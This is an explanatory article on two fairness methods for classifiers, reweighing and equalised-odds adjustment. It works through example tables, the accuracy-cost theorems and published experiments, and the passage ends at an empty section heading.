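# Reweighing and equalised-odds adjustment: two early methods for making classifiers fair

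## What problem were the two methods meant to solve?

Reweighing and equalised-odds adjustment are two statistical methods for reducing differences in how an automated decision rule treats groups of people, such as women and men. Both come from the study of fairness in machine learning, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes as the prevention of unjustified disparities between individuals or groups. Reweighing changes the data from which a computer derives the rule, while equalised-odds adjustment keeps the finished rule and changes some of its decisions.

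The rule is a classifier, which gives each person a yes-or-no prediction, such as "will repay". To build one, a bank starts with its records of past borrowers. Each record holds facts from the time of the application, such as income and credit history, and a label for the outcome, either repaid or defaulted. A learning algorithm then searches for patterns that connect the facts to the label. The result is usually a score for each applicant, which is higher when repayment is more likely. The bank picks a threshold and lends to everyone whose score lies above it. As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in their textbook chapter *Classification*, the best threshold is a repayment probability of one half if both kinds of mistake cost the same, and it is higher if a bad loan costs more than a missed good one.

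Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe three situations in which this ordinary procedure goes wrong. In one, an employment bureau trains a classifier on its past placements and counts a match as successful if the company hired the candidate. Companies had systematically favoured Caucasian men for higher board positions, so the classifier will learn the same preference. In another, several researchers survey hospital patients in different regions, and one researcher diagnoses anxiety more readily than the rest, so the patients in that region appear more anxious than they are.

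In their mortgage case, by contrast, the labels are correct. A borrower whose family can help after a job loss is a safer risk, but the bank cannot observe family support. If ethnicity correlates with that support, using it as a stand-in makes the predictions more accurate. Kamiran and Calders still consider this unacceptable, on both ethical and legal grounds. The choice of a fairness criterion therefore depends a good deal on whether the labels record somebody's past decisions, as at the employment bureau, or what actually happened, as with the mortgage.

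### Three criteria on one table of counts

Suppose a bank receives 200 loan applications, 100 from each of two groups. The characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex or race, is called the protected attribute (Kamiran and Calders say "sensitive attribute"). The counts below are invented and include who would repay, which no real bank knows in advance.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
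| Would repay, approved | 48 | 18 |
| Would repay, refused | 12 | 12 |
| Would default, approved | 12 | 7 |
| Would default, refused | 28 | 63 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group whose outcome is positive: 60% in Group 1 and 30% in Group 2. The true positive rate is the share of truly positive people who get a positive prediction. Here it is 48 out of 60, or 80%, in Group 1, and 18 out of 30, or 60%, in Group 2. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative people who get a positive prediction, which comes to 12 out of 40 (30%) and 7 out of 70 (10%). The bank turns away twelve good borrowers in each group, which looks even-handed until one divides by the number of good borrowers. Overall accuracy hides the problem too: the bank is right about 76% of Group 1 and 81% of Group 2. (In some applications, such as predicting default, the "positive" class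 is the bad outcome, and then the two error rates swap their meaning.)

Write Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the true outcome and A for the group. Demographic parity requires every group to receive positive predictions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2).

The bank approves 60% of Group 1 and 25% of Group 2, so it misses parity by 35 percentage points. Kamiran and Calders call this gap "discrimination". They subtract the disadvantaged group's rate from the favoured group's, so a negative figure means the disadvantaged group has the higher rate.

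Equalised odds is the criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

Under this condition, if someone already knows whether an applicant would repay, knowing the applicant's group doesn't help them guess the bank's decision. The bank in the table doesn't meet the condition, because each rate differs by 20 percentage points between the groups. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, add the two gaps to get a single measure that ranges from 0 to 2. For this bank it would be 0.4.

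Equal opportunity, also from Hardt and colleagues, keeps only the y = 1 half of the condition. People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but the condition doesn't cover people who would default. The bank fails this test too, because its true positive rates differ by 20 percentage points. If it relaxed its standard for Group 2 so that 24 of the repayers and 14 of the defaulters there got loans, the true positive rate would be 80% in both groups and equal opportunity would hold. Equalised odds would still fail, because the false positive rates would be 30% in Group 1 and 20% in Group 2. If the bank approved seven more defaulters in Group 2, equalised odds would hold too.

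Even then the bank would approve 60 people in Group 1 and only 45 in Group 2. A group's approval rate equals its true positive rate times the base rate, plus its false positive rate times one minus the base rate. If two groups share both error rates, their approval rates must therefore differ by

(true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in base rates),

which in this case is 0.5 × 30, or 15 points. Demographic parity and equalised odds can hold together only if the base rates are equal, or if the true and false positive rates are equal, in which case the decisions have no connection with repayment at all. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prove the same result for scores.

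The conflict is sharpest for a predictor that makes no mistakes, and Hardt and colleagues base much of their case against demographic parity on this example. With 100 people in each group, such a predictor would approve 60 in Group 1 and 30 in Group 2. It satisfies equalised odds because both groups have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero, but it fails demographic parity because their approval rates differ by 30 percentage points. Each changed decision moves that gap by one point, so reaching parity would take at least 30 wrong decisions, whether the bank refuses good borrowers in Group 1, lends to people in Group 2 who will default, or does both.

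Hardt and colleagues also object that demographic parity puts no condition on who within each group is approved, a point they credit to earlier work by Dwork and colleagues. A company could hire carefully from one group and carelessly from another, at the same rate. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that the carelessly chosen recruits will then perform worse, giving their group a bad track record. This can happen without malice, since a company may have much less data on one of the groups.

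These arguments look strong for loans but much weaker for the employment bureau. If the label is a past hiring decision, a "perfect" predictor copies the companies' preference for Caucasian men exactly. It satisfies equalised odds because it makes no errors in any group, yet the gap between groups in positive predictions is as large as it was in the old decisions. Some people also defend demographic parity because they believe all groups have an equal claim to acceptance. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that it is also popular because it is often the easiest criterion to handle mathematically.

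### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Removing the protected attribute from the data before training, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness", often fails to make a classifier fair because other columns carry the same information. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that an employer can strip gender and ethnicity from résumés, but geographic location can still encode them. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives names and browsing histories as other examples of such proxies.

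Columns that each correlate only slightly with group membership can together reveal it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use the example of visits to pinterest.com, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. One such fact is nearly useless for guessing a person's gender, but a browsing history contains many of them, and together they allow fairly accurate guesses. If the deleted group column would have helped the predictions, a learning algorithm will find the same signal in the remaining columns, so deleting it can leave the classifier essentially unchanged.

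Kamiran and Calders tested how much deleting the protected attribute helps. They trained a decision tree, a classifier that sorts people through a sequence of questions, on four datasets, with and without that attribute. On US census data for 48,842 people, the tree predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute was sex. In the data, the share of high earners was 19.45 percentage points higher among men than among women. The gap in the share predicted to be high earners was 16.48 points with the sex column and 16.65 points without it. On Dutch census data for 60,420 people, where the tree predicted whether someone held a prestigious occupation, deleting the protected attribute reduced the gap in positive predictions from 34.91 points to 17.92.

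The results on the other two datasets were closer to those on the US census data. The gap fell from 11.09 to 9.32 points on German credit records, and from 40.14 to 38.07 points on data about crime in US communities. The increase of 0.17 points on the census data is too small to suggest that deletion did harm, but deletion had almost no effect there. Even on the Dutch data, where it helped most, about half of the gap remained. Kamiran and Calders call this persistence the "redlining effect".

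The difference between the two countries may come from the other columns in the data. The US census data have a column for family relationship whose values include "husband" and "wife", so it still reveals the sex of many married people after the sex column is deleted. The Dutch data have a column for position in the household, with values such as spouse or child, which is probably a looser guide to sex. This explanation is a guess, because Kamiran and Calders did not separate out the contribution of each column.

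Kamiran and Calders tried deleting the proxies as well, starting with the column most strongly correlated with sex, then the next, and so on. The gap shrank, but accuracy typically fell too, as one would expect when a deleted column carries information about both the group and the outcome. In the US census data, for instance, Le Quy and colleagues found about seven times as many men as women working more than 40 hours a week, and working hours clearly affect income.

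The US census figures come from a 1994 survey dataset that hundreds of fairness papers have used as a test bed. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) reconstructed a larger version from the original sources and found peculiarities in the 1994 dataset that limit how far results on it carry over to other settings. The experiment shows that deletion can fail almost completely, but four datasets are too few to establish how often it fails elsewhere.

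### Where in the process each method acts

Researchers sort fairness methods into three groups by the stage at which they intervene, and recent surveys such as *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) still use this division. Pre-processing changes the training data, so any standard learning algorithm can then be used, but it often comes without strong guarantees about the final model's accuracy, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). In-processing changes the training procedure itself, as Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy did in 2010 when they built decision trees under a non-discrimination constraint. It can reach the best balance of accuracy and fairness because training optimises both at once, but each such method suits only certain kinds of model and requires access to the training process. Post-processing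 changes a trained model's decisions, so even someone who bought the model and cannot retrain it can use this approach.

Reweighing is a pre-processing method that Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009) introduced in a data-mining workshop paper, *Building classifiers with independency constraints*. A longer article by Kamiran and Calders appeared online in December 2011 and in a journal's 2012 volume. The method leaves the labels unchanged and gives each training example a weight, based only on the person's group and label, so that group and label are statistically independent in the weighted data. The finished classifier does not need anyone's group as an input. Kamiran and Calders wanted this because they thought it contradictory to use the protected attribute in decisions that are not supposed to depend on it.

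Equalised-odds adjustment, which Hardt, Price and Srebro published in 2016, is a post-processing method. It combines a model's output with the person's group, and generally some randomness, to produce decisions with equal error rates across groups. It therefore needs the protected attribute at decision time, a requirement Kamiran and Calders had hoped to avoid.

Specialists in educational and employment testing worked out similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, before either method existed. In 1971, Robert Thorndike proposed that each group's rate of positive predictions should match its rate of positive outcomes, and suggested a post-processing step to achieve this. Nancy Cole described an equivalent of equal opportunity in 1973.

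Both methods try to meet a fairness condition while keeping predictions useful. Fairness alone is not enough, because a bank that refuses every applicant satisfies all three criteria. Reweighing targets demographic parity, and its inventors had in mind cases where the labels come from a biased process or where group membership stands in for something unobserved. Equalised-odds adjustment targets error rates, which are meaningful only if the recorded outcomes are trustworthy, so Hardt and colleagues tell users to choose a reliable target variable.

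Neither team presented its criterion as a complete account of fairness. Kamiran and Calders conceded that requiring a zero gap is often too strict. If more men than women have caused several car accidents, they wrote, an insurer may reasonably turn away more men because of their accident records. Hardt and colleagues said that satisfying equalised odds does not prove a classifier fair.

The difference in aims affects any comparison between the two methods. Once the bank in the table has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups, it fully meets Hardt and colleagues' standard but still shows 15 points of discrimination by Kamiran and Calders' measure.

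## How does reweighing work, and what did its authors find?

Suppose half the people in a training set are women and 60% of all the labels are positive. If sex and label had nothing to do with each other, women with positive labels would make up 30% of the data. If they make up only 20%, reweighing gives each of them a weight of 30/20, or 1.5, and the learning algorithm counts each of their records one and a half times. For a person in group s with label c, the general formula is

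W(s, c) = P(s) × P(c) / P(s, c).

Here P(s) is the share of the data in group s, P(c) is the share with label c, and P(s, c) is the share with both. The numerator is the share expected if group and label were independent, and the denominator is the actual share.

Kamiran and Calders give the procedure as follows:

1. Count the people in each group, the people with each label, and the people in each of the four combinations of group and label.
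2. Compute a weight for each combination.
3. Attach to every person the weight of their combination.
4. Train a classifier on the weighted data, with any learning algorithm that accepts weights.

Reweighing has no parameters to tune. AIF360, an open-source toolkit of fairness methods, computes the same four weights from counts and multiplies them by any weights the records already have, as survey records often do.

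### Ten job applicants

Kamiran and Calders illustrate the method with ten job applicants, five men and five women. The company accepted four of the men and two of the women, a gap of 40 percentage points.

| | Number | Calculation | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, accepted | 2 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, accepted | 4 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.75 | 3 |
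| Men, rejected | 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.1 | 2 | 2 |

In the weighted data, both sexes have an acceptance rate of three in five, so the gap is zero. The weights still add up to ten people, five of each sex, with six acceptances.

The same thing happens in any dataset. If n people include n_s members of group s, n_c people with label c and n_sc people with both, the weighted size of that combination is

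n_sc × (n_s × n_c) / (n × n_sc) = n_s × n_c / n.

Dividing by the group's size, n_s, leaves n_c / n. This is the overall share of people with that label, so it is the same for every group.

In the example, the one rejected man has the largest weight. His record is a tenth of the data but carries a fifth of the total weight, so an error in it would matter twice as much as before. A single error matters less in a larger dataset, although rare combinations of group and label still get large weights. The weight for a positive label is the overall rate of positive labels divided by the group's own rate. In the US census data, about 24% of people are high earners, including roughly 30% of men and 11% of women, so a high-earning woman gets a weight of about 2.2 and a high-earning man about 0.8.

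Many learning algorithms work by counting, and for these the weighted counts replace the ordinary ones. A decision-tree algorithm, for instance, picks the question that best separates positive from negative labels. One way to rate a question is the Gini index, which for each branch is the chance that two records drawn at random (with replacement) have different labels. For the ten applicants, the index is 0.48 before any split. Splitting them by sex lowers the average over the two branches to 0.40, so sex is a useful question. With the weights, the average stays at 0.48, so splitting by sex no longer helps. The weights can also be seen as penalties for mistakes, so a mistake about an accepted woman now counts twice as much as a mistake about an accepted man.

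The other columns still carry information about sex, though. All three applicants for education jobs were women, and the company rejected all three. With or without the weights, a rule that follows the majority outcome for each job type would accept applicants for board and healthcare jobs and reject applicants for education jobs. It would accept all five men and two of the five women, a gap of 60 percentage points. Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013), in *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, acknowledge that pre-processing gives no guarantee about the gap in the final classifier's predictions. They thought cleaner training data would probably reduce the gap, and relied on experiments to measure how much.

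### Relabelling and resampling

Their other pre-processing methods aim at the same independence between group and label by different means. The most direct is "massaging", which Kamiran and Calders introduced in *Classifying without discriminating* (2009) and which changes some of the labels. It begins by training an ordinary classifier to score everyone in the data. People in the disadvantaged group with negative labels then go in one list, highest score first, and people in the favoured group with positive labels go in another, lowest score first. The method flips the labels of the first M people on each list, where

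M = gap × (size of disadvantaged group) × (size of favoured group) / (total number of people).

For the ten applicants, M is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1, or one flip on each list. In the US census data, M is about 2,105, so about 4,210 people, or 8.6% of the data, would get a label that contradicts their record. Kamiran and Calders call this "rather intrusive" and offer reweighing to avoid it.

For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders build a new training set in which each combination of group and label is as large as it would be if group and label were independent. Uniform sampling draws people at random within each combination, so some appear more than once and others drop out. Preferential sampling instead duplicates or drops the people whose scores are closest to the borderline.

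The difference is clearest for the four borderline applicants in the example. Their scores come from a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates the probability of acceptance by combining the evidence from each column as if the columns were unrelated.

| Applicant | Score | Reweighing | Massaging | Preferential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, rejected for an education job | 40% | counts 0.67 times | becomes "accepted" | drops out |
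| Man, accepted for a healthcare job | 69% | counts 0.75 times | becomes "rejected" | drops out |
| Woman, accepted for a healthcare job | 76% | counts 1.5 times | no change | appears twice |
| Man, rejected for a healthcare job | 30% | counts 2 times | no change | appears twice |

Massaging and preferential sampling leave the other six applicants unchanged. Reweighing changes the weight of all ten, and it gives an accepted woman with a score of 93% the same weight, 1.5, as the accepted woman with 76%.

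The focus on borderline cases rests on a theory of how discrimination happens. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes a decision-maker who scores each candidate on merit, adds a fixed amount for men and subtracts it for women, then accepts everyone above a threshold. Very strong candidates are accepted and very weak ones rejected whatever their sex, so the bias changes the outcome only for people near the threshold. Their labels are therefore the most worth correcting. If the bias works differently, for example by keeping even outstanding women out of board positions, this argument for focusing on borderline cases no longer holds.

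### What the authors assumed

Kamiran and Calders want the most accurate classifier that has no gap, and they measure accuracy against the recorded labels. This is natural in the mortgage case, where the labels are correct. It is odd at the employment bureau, because a classifier that perfectly undid the companies' bias would be marked wrong for each old decision it reversed. Kamiran and Calders admit that the choice is debatable in that case. They argue that any other measure would require a guess about which labels are wrong, and would then favour whichever method shared that guess. That seems a fair reason for using recorded labels to compare methods, but it doesn't help an employer decide how much accuracy is worth keeping.

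They also assume that the finished classifier does not use the protected attribute, both because of the contradiction mentioned earlier and for a legal reason. A decision-maker who knows an applicant's group can cancel out a bias by favouring the disadvantaged group directly, but may then have to defend this "reverse discrimination" in court.

Finally, the overall share of positive predictions should be close to the share of positive labels in the data, because a bank has limited money to lend and a university has limited places. All four pre-processing methods keep this share in the training data, but the trained classifier may not reproduce it. Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, trained classifiers on half of the US census data and tested them on the other half, where 24.7% of people were high earners. Without the sex column, a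 decision tree predicted high earnings for 19.6% of people and naive Bayes for 14.4%. With massaging, these shares rose to 22.9% and 15.4%.

The gap tends to shrink as positive predictions become rare, so Žliobaitė divides it by the largest gap possible at the same overall rate, which would occur if positive outcomes went to everyone in the favoured group before anyone in the other group. The ordinary tree's predictions look slightly fairer than the census labels on the raw gap (17.9 points against 19.9), but only because the tree makes fewer positive predictions. After the division, the gap is larger in the predictions (61.8%) than in the labels (54.4%).

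Kamiran and Calders also consider only one protected attribute with two values. The weight formula works for any number of groups, but they expected problems with several attributes at once. Black women might be at a disadvantage while white women are at an advantage, and comparing all women with all men would hide this difference. Removing a gap between the sexes can also create one between age groups, according to Kamiran and colleagues.

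### What closing the gap costs in accuracy

Kamiran and Calders worked out how much accuracy any classifier must lose, at minimum, to reduce the gap. They start with a perfect classifier, whose predictions all match the labels and therefore have the same gap as the labels. To shrink the gap without changing the overall number of positive predictions, one has to swap predictions between the groups, changing a correct negative prediction to positive in the disadvantaged group and a correct positive prediction to negative in the favoured group. Each swap adds two errors, which lowers accuracy by 2/d, and shrinks the gap by 1/d_b + 1/d_w, where d_b and d_w are the sizes of the disadvantaged and favoured groups and d is the total.

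- It makes two predictions wrong, so accuracy falls by 2/d.
- It raises the disadvantaged group's rate by 1/d_b and lowers the favoured group's by 1/d_w, so the gap shrinks by 1/d_b + 1/d_w, which equals d / (d_b × d_w).

Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the theorem:

accuracy lost = 2 × (d_b/d) × (d_w/d) × gap removed.

The census data contain 16,192 women and 32,650 men, so removing each point of the gap lowers accuracy by 2 × 0.332 × 0.668, or about 0.44 points. Removing the whole gap of 19.45 points lowers accuracy by about 8.6 points. Massaging also relabels about 8.6% of people, because it makes exactly these swaps in the training labels.

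If the overall number of positive predictions may change, altering predictions only in the smaller group loses less accuracy, because each change moves that group's rate further. The accuracy lost per point of gap closed then equals the smaller group's share of the population. In the census data, this means making extra positive predictions for women, which lowers accuracy by about 6.4 points in total. When the groups are equal in size, both formulas give a loss of half a point of accuracy per point of gap, as in the earlier lending example.

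Real classifiers are already wrong some of the time, so changing their predictions lowers accuracy less than it would for a perfect classifier. If each prediction has an 86% chance of being right, changing 100 of them will, on average, make 86 wrong and correct 14, a net loss of 72 correct predictions. Kamiran and Calders' second theorem therefore multiplies the perfect classifier's loss of accuracy by (2 × accuracy − 1). Their decision tree for census data had an accuracy of 86.05% and a gap of 16.48 points, so closing the gap by random swaps would lower accuracy by about 5.3 points. The theorem assumes that every prediction is equally likely to be right, which is true of few real classifiers, so the figure is best read as a rough guide.

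Random changes lose more accuracy than necessary if the classifier produces scores. Kamiran and Calders considered giving each group its own cut-off, so that a woman might need a score of 0.4 and a man 0.6. The first predictions to change are then the least certain ones, and changing them reduces accuracy very little. As the cut-offs move further apart, the changes reach people with clearer scores, and more accuracy is lost for each point by which the gap narrows. Kamiran and Calders did not derive a formula for this loss. They computed the best pairs of cut-offs on the census data for a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the labels of the most similar people in the training data). For all three, the cut-offs gave considerably better combinations of accuracy and gap than random changes did.

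They nevertheless set the idea aside because it requires the decision-maker to look up each person's group. They kept the results as "top-lines", a standard that a classifier without this information could approach but in theory never beat. Kamiran later changed his approach. In *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control* (2017), Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues leave the training data unchanged and revise uncertain predictions according to group. In the simplest case, this amounts to a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group and a higher one for the favoured group. One of their reasons was that, with pre-processing, a firm that wants to address age as well as sex has to process its data again, which they believed had discouraged people from using such methods.

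### The experiments

Kamiran and Calders used the US and Dutch census data and 1,994 records of crime in US communities to test how close pre-processing could come to those top-lines. For the crime data, they divided communities by the share of Black residents and predicted whether the level of violent crime was major or minor. They combined five treatments of the data (reweighing, uniform sampling, preferential sampling, and massaging with either of two scoring methods) with five learning algorithms: naive Bayes, the decision tree program J48, and nearest-neighbour classifiers using one, three or seven neighbours.

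Kamiran and Calders tested each of the 25 combinations with ten-fold cross-validation. They split the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They altered only the training parts, so they measured how a classifier trained on adjusted data performs on unaltered records. They ran all the learning algorithms with default settings.

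On the US census data, preferential sampling reduced the J48 tree's gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points and its accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. By the second theorem, removing that much of the gap through random changes would lower accuracy by at least 3.1 points, compared with the tree's loss of 1.75. Still, 1.75 points is almost a fifth of the tree's original advantage over predicting low earnings for everybody, which would be right 76.3% of the time.

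In this run the tree could use a person's sex at prediction, contrary to Kamiran and colleagues' assumption. They ran the whole experiment with and without sex available at prediction and found very similar results. When the classifiers could not use sex, preferential sampling cut the seven-neighbour classifier's gap from 17.93 points to 0.11. They report that pre-processing also cut the gap of a tree without access to sex to 3.32 points, with an accuracy of 84.44%.

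Massaging and preferential sampling best combined high accuracy with a small gap. Reweighing and uniform sampling did less well, although reweighing kept accuracy high. This is probably because reweighing and uniform sampling treat everyone with the same group and label alike, while the other two methods concentrate on borderline cases, where changes reduce accuracy least. Almost all the combinations tested, including those with reweighing, still beat deleting sex and its closest proxies. On the Dutch and crime data, too, pre-processing greatly reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy.

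Pre-processing removed more of the gap with "unstable" learning algorithms, such as decision trees, whose output can change a lot when a few training records change. Kamiran and Calders tested this by combining massaging with nearest-neighbour classifiers that used between 1 and 19 neighbours. With more neighbours, accuracy and the remaining gap both went up. This makes sense because a few altered labels carry less weight in a vote among many neighbours. They recommend an unstable algorithm if reducing the gap matters most, and a stable one if accuracy does.

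Žliobaitė's test of massaging gave less favourable results. The J48 tree's gap fell from 17.9 to 6.1 points and its accuracy from 85.0% to 83.5%, but the gap of naive Bayes fell only from 10.9 to 6.8 points. Žliobaitė also varied the threshold for a positive prediction. At many thresholds massaging did not remove the gap exactly, and at some it overcorrected and left men at a disadvantage. A firm that changes its threshold after training therefore cannot assume that the gap will stay the same.

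### When part of the gap has an explanation

The authors also came to doubt whether the whole gap should be removed. Žliobaitė and colleagues imagine a university with two programmes, medicine and computer science, and 1,000 applicants of each sex. Medicine admits 20% of applicants of either sex, and computer science admits 40%. But 800 of the women apply to medicine and 800 of the men apply to computer science, so the university admits 24% of women and 36% of men overall.

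Reweighing would treat this 12-point gap as discrimination. An admitted woman would get a weight of 0.30/0.24, or 1.25, and an admitted man 0.30/0.36, or 0.83. In the weighted data, the overall rates would both be 30%, but medicine would appear to admit 25% of women and 16% of men. Žliobaitė and colleagues call this reverse discrimination and criticise earlier methods, including their own, for producing it. Reweighing is still widely used. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) used simulated medical data with accurate labels and found that reweighing can increase the number of missed cases in the group with the higher base rate.

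In Žliobaitė and colleagues' second example, the university does discriminate. Medicine admits 15% of women and 25% of men, computer science admits 35% and 45%, and the overall gap is 22 points. To find how much of the gap the choice of programme explains, they estimate each programme's admission rate without bias by averaging the men's and women's rates, which gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. This assumes that the bias raises the men's rate by about as much as it lowers the women's. At those rates 24% of women and 36% of men would get in, so the choice of programme explains 12 points of the gap and leaves 10 unexplained. Using medicine's actual overall rate of 17% would be a mistake, because most of its applicants are women and the bias has already lowered that rate. Medicine would look more selective than it is, and women would be penalised for choosing it.

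Žliobaitė and colleagues apply massaging or preferential sampling separately within each programme, so that men and women who apply to the same programme are accepted at the same rate. Somebody has to decide which columns count as a legitimate explanation for a difference, and they leave that to the law or to experts in the field. In the US census data, they think working hours may justify a difference in pay, but being a husband or a wife does not, because it is too closely tied to sex.

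## What does reweighing do to the classifier trained on it?

Training a classifier on reweighed data has much the same effect as training it on the original data and then setting a separate threshold for each group. A short calculation shows this for a model that takes the group as an input, is flexible enough to learn the true probabilities, and has plenty of training data.

### A separate threshold for each group

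Take all the women with one particular set of features, and let p be the share of them whose label is positive. On the original data the model learns p, so the odds of a positive label are p / (1 − p). Reweighing multiplies the positive records among these women by W(s, +), the weight for women with positive labels, and the negative records by W(s, −). The model then learns the odds

p / (1 − p) × W(s, +) / W(s, −).

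If the classifier predicts "positive" whenever its probability is above one half, these odds must be above 1, which happens when

p > W(s, −) / (W(s, +) + W(s, −)).

The right-hand side is the group's threshold on the original probability. Among the ten job applicants, an accepted woman has a weight of 1.5 and a rejected woman 0.67, so the threshold for women is 0.67 / 2.17, or 0.31. For men it is 2 / 2.75, or 0.73. If a man and a woman each had an even chance of being accepted under the company's old practice, the woman would now get a positive prediction and the man a negative one. In the US census data, the thresholds are about 0.28 for women and 0.58 for men.

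The ratio of the two weights equals the overall odds of a positive label divided by the group's own odds. The company accepted six applicants and rejected four, so the overall odds were 1.5. The women's odds were 2 to 3, or 0.67, so reweighing multiplies them by 2.25. The men's odds were 4 to 1, so reweighing multiplies them by 0.375. Everyone in a group gets the same multiplier, so reweighing doesn't change how two women rank relative to each other.

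Kamiran and Calders had decided against separate thresholds for men and women, but a flexible model that includes the sex column applies them anyway, though nobody openly chose them. Without the column, the model learns a single probability for all the men and women who share a set of features, and the multiplier on the odds blends the two groups' weights. For features that occur almost only among women, such as the value "wife" in the US census data, the odds rise nearly as much as they would with the column. The odds do not change if the mix of men and women among positive records with those features matches the mix among all positive records, and the same holds for negative records.

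### Why balanced data can still give unbalanced predictions

A classifier trained on the weighted data generally doesn't give both groups positive predictions at the same rate, even though group and label are independent in that data. The reason is easiest to see in a simplified case where, among people with the same label, features have the same distribution in both groups. Men and women who would repay a loan then have the same distribution of incomes and credit histories, as do men and women who would default, so the groups differ only in their base rates.

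1. In the original data, the share of people with group s, label c and features x is P(s, c) × P(x | c).
2. Multiplying by the weight turns this into P(s) × P(c) × P(x | c).
3. The group now appears only in the factor P(s), so it carries no information about the label or the features. The best classifier ignores it and uses the features alone.
4. Truly positive people have the same features in both groups, so the same share of them get a positive prediction. This is also true of truly negative people. The classifier therefore satisfies equalised odds.

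The formula for approval rates gives a remaining gap of (true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in base rates). Suppose the classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, and the base rates are 80% for men and 40% for women, as among the ten applicants. It approves 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the men and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 44%, of the women. The gap is 24 points, compared with 40 in the labels. The same classifier approves 56% of each group in the weighted data, but later applicants have no weights.

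The thresholds lead to the same result. A man's original odds are six times those of a woman with identical features (4 against 0.67), purely because of the base rates. The multipliers, 0.375 for men and 2.25 for women, differ by the same factor in the opposite direction, so they cancel the difference exactly. In this special case, a method designed for demographic parity therefore meets Hardt and colleagues' criterion instead.

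Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, prove a version of this result for the training data, under the same assumption. They also tested ordinary reweighing on two real datasets. On 1,190 heart-disease records, the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 12.0 points to 1.0, and accuracy fell from 82.8% to 80.7%. On German credit records, the average of the gaps in the two error rates fell from 7.1 points to 0.4, but the gap in true positive rates rose from 2.1 points to 3.1. Equalised odds held only roughly, as expected when the assumption is only roughly true.

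The assumption can be loosened a little. Features that mark the group but are otherwise unrelated to the outcome do no harm, because they stop being predictive once group and label are independent. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* by training a network to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5. They covered the top of each image with red or blue noise. The colour served as the "group" and, in the original images, strongly predicted the answer. They then tested the network on images in which colour and answer were unrelated. The network trained on the original images got 72% of these right, but only 38% in the worst combination of colour and answer. Training on balanced data, with the same distribution that Kamiran and Calders' weights produce, raised these figures to 88% and 84% and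 nearly eliminated the differences in error rates.

Balancing failed when the colour of the noise depended on both the digit and the group. The network could no longer separate the two influences, and in the worst combination it got almost every image wrong. Many real features probably mix influences in this way. A person's working hours, for example, may depend on both sex and occupation, so no weighting by sex and label can make them measure only one.

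In another of their experiments, the text of an Amazon review determined its label, whether readers found the review helpful. Balancing reduced the differences in error rates between two artificial groups of reviews from 0.54 to 0.06. But the model was right about only 57% of reviews, compared with 66% for a model whose training data had equal numbers of each label. Each model was tested on data like its own training data. Schrouff and colleagues conclude that people should work out what causes what in their data before balancing it.

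They also added a green cross to the digit images as a second clue and balanced only the colour. Accuracy was then 65% overall and 56% in the worst combination. *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* reports a similar problem with patients. Weighting them by neighbourhood deprivation reduced bias on that attribute but increased it between racial groups. Weighting by language widened a small gap between patients who did not speak English and the rest. The ratio of true positive rates between the two groups went from 0.91 to 1.35, and the ratio of false positive rates from 0.84 to 0.29, where 1 means equality.

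For some models, such as logistic regression, reweighing offers a weaker guarantee that needs no assumption about the features. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. If the group is one of the features and the model has no penalty on large coefficients, the weighted average of the predicted probabilities in each group equals that group's share of positive labels in the weighted training data. Reweighing makes this share the same in every group, so the weighted averages are also the same.

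Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021) found in *FairBalance* that weights alone can achieve equalised odds only if all groups have equal shares of positives. They go further and weight each group to be half positive and half negative. In every group, the average predicted probability for truly positive people and the average for truly negative people then add up to 1. So if one group's average is 10 points higher than another's among truly positive people, it must be 10 points lower among truly negative people. The two gaps average to zero, but both can still be large.

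These half-and-half weights also change how many people get positive predictions. By the threshold formula, they have the same effect as predicting "positive" for anyone whose probability exceeds their group's base rate. In the US census data, the thresholds would be about 0.11 for women and 0.30 for men, both far below one half. Reweighing avoids this side effect because it keeps the overall share of positive labels.

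### How missed cases move between groups

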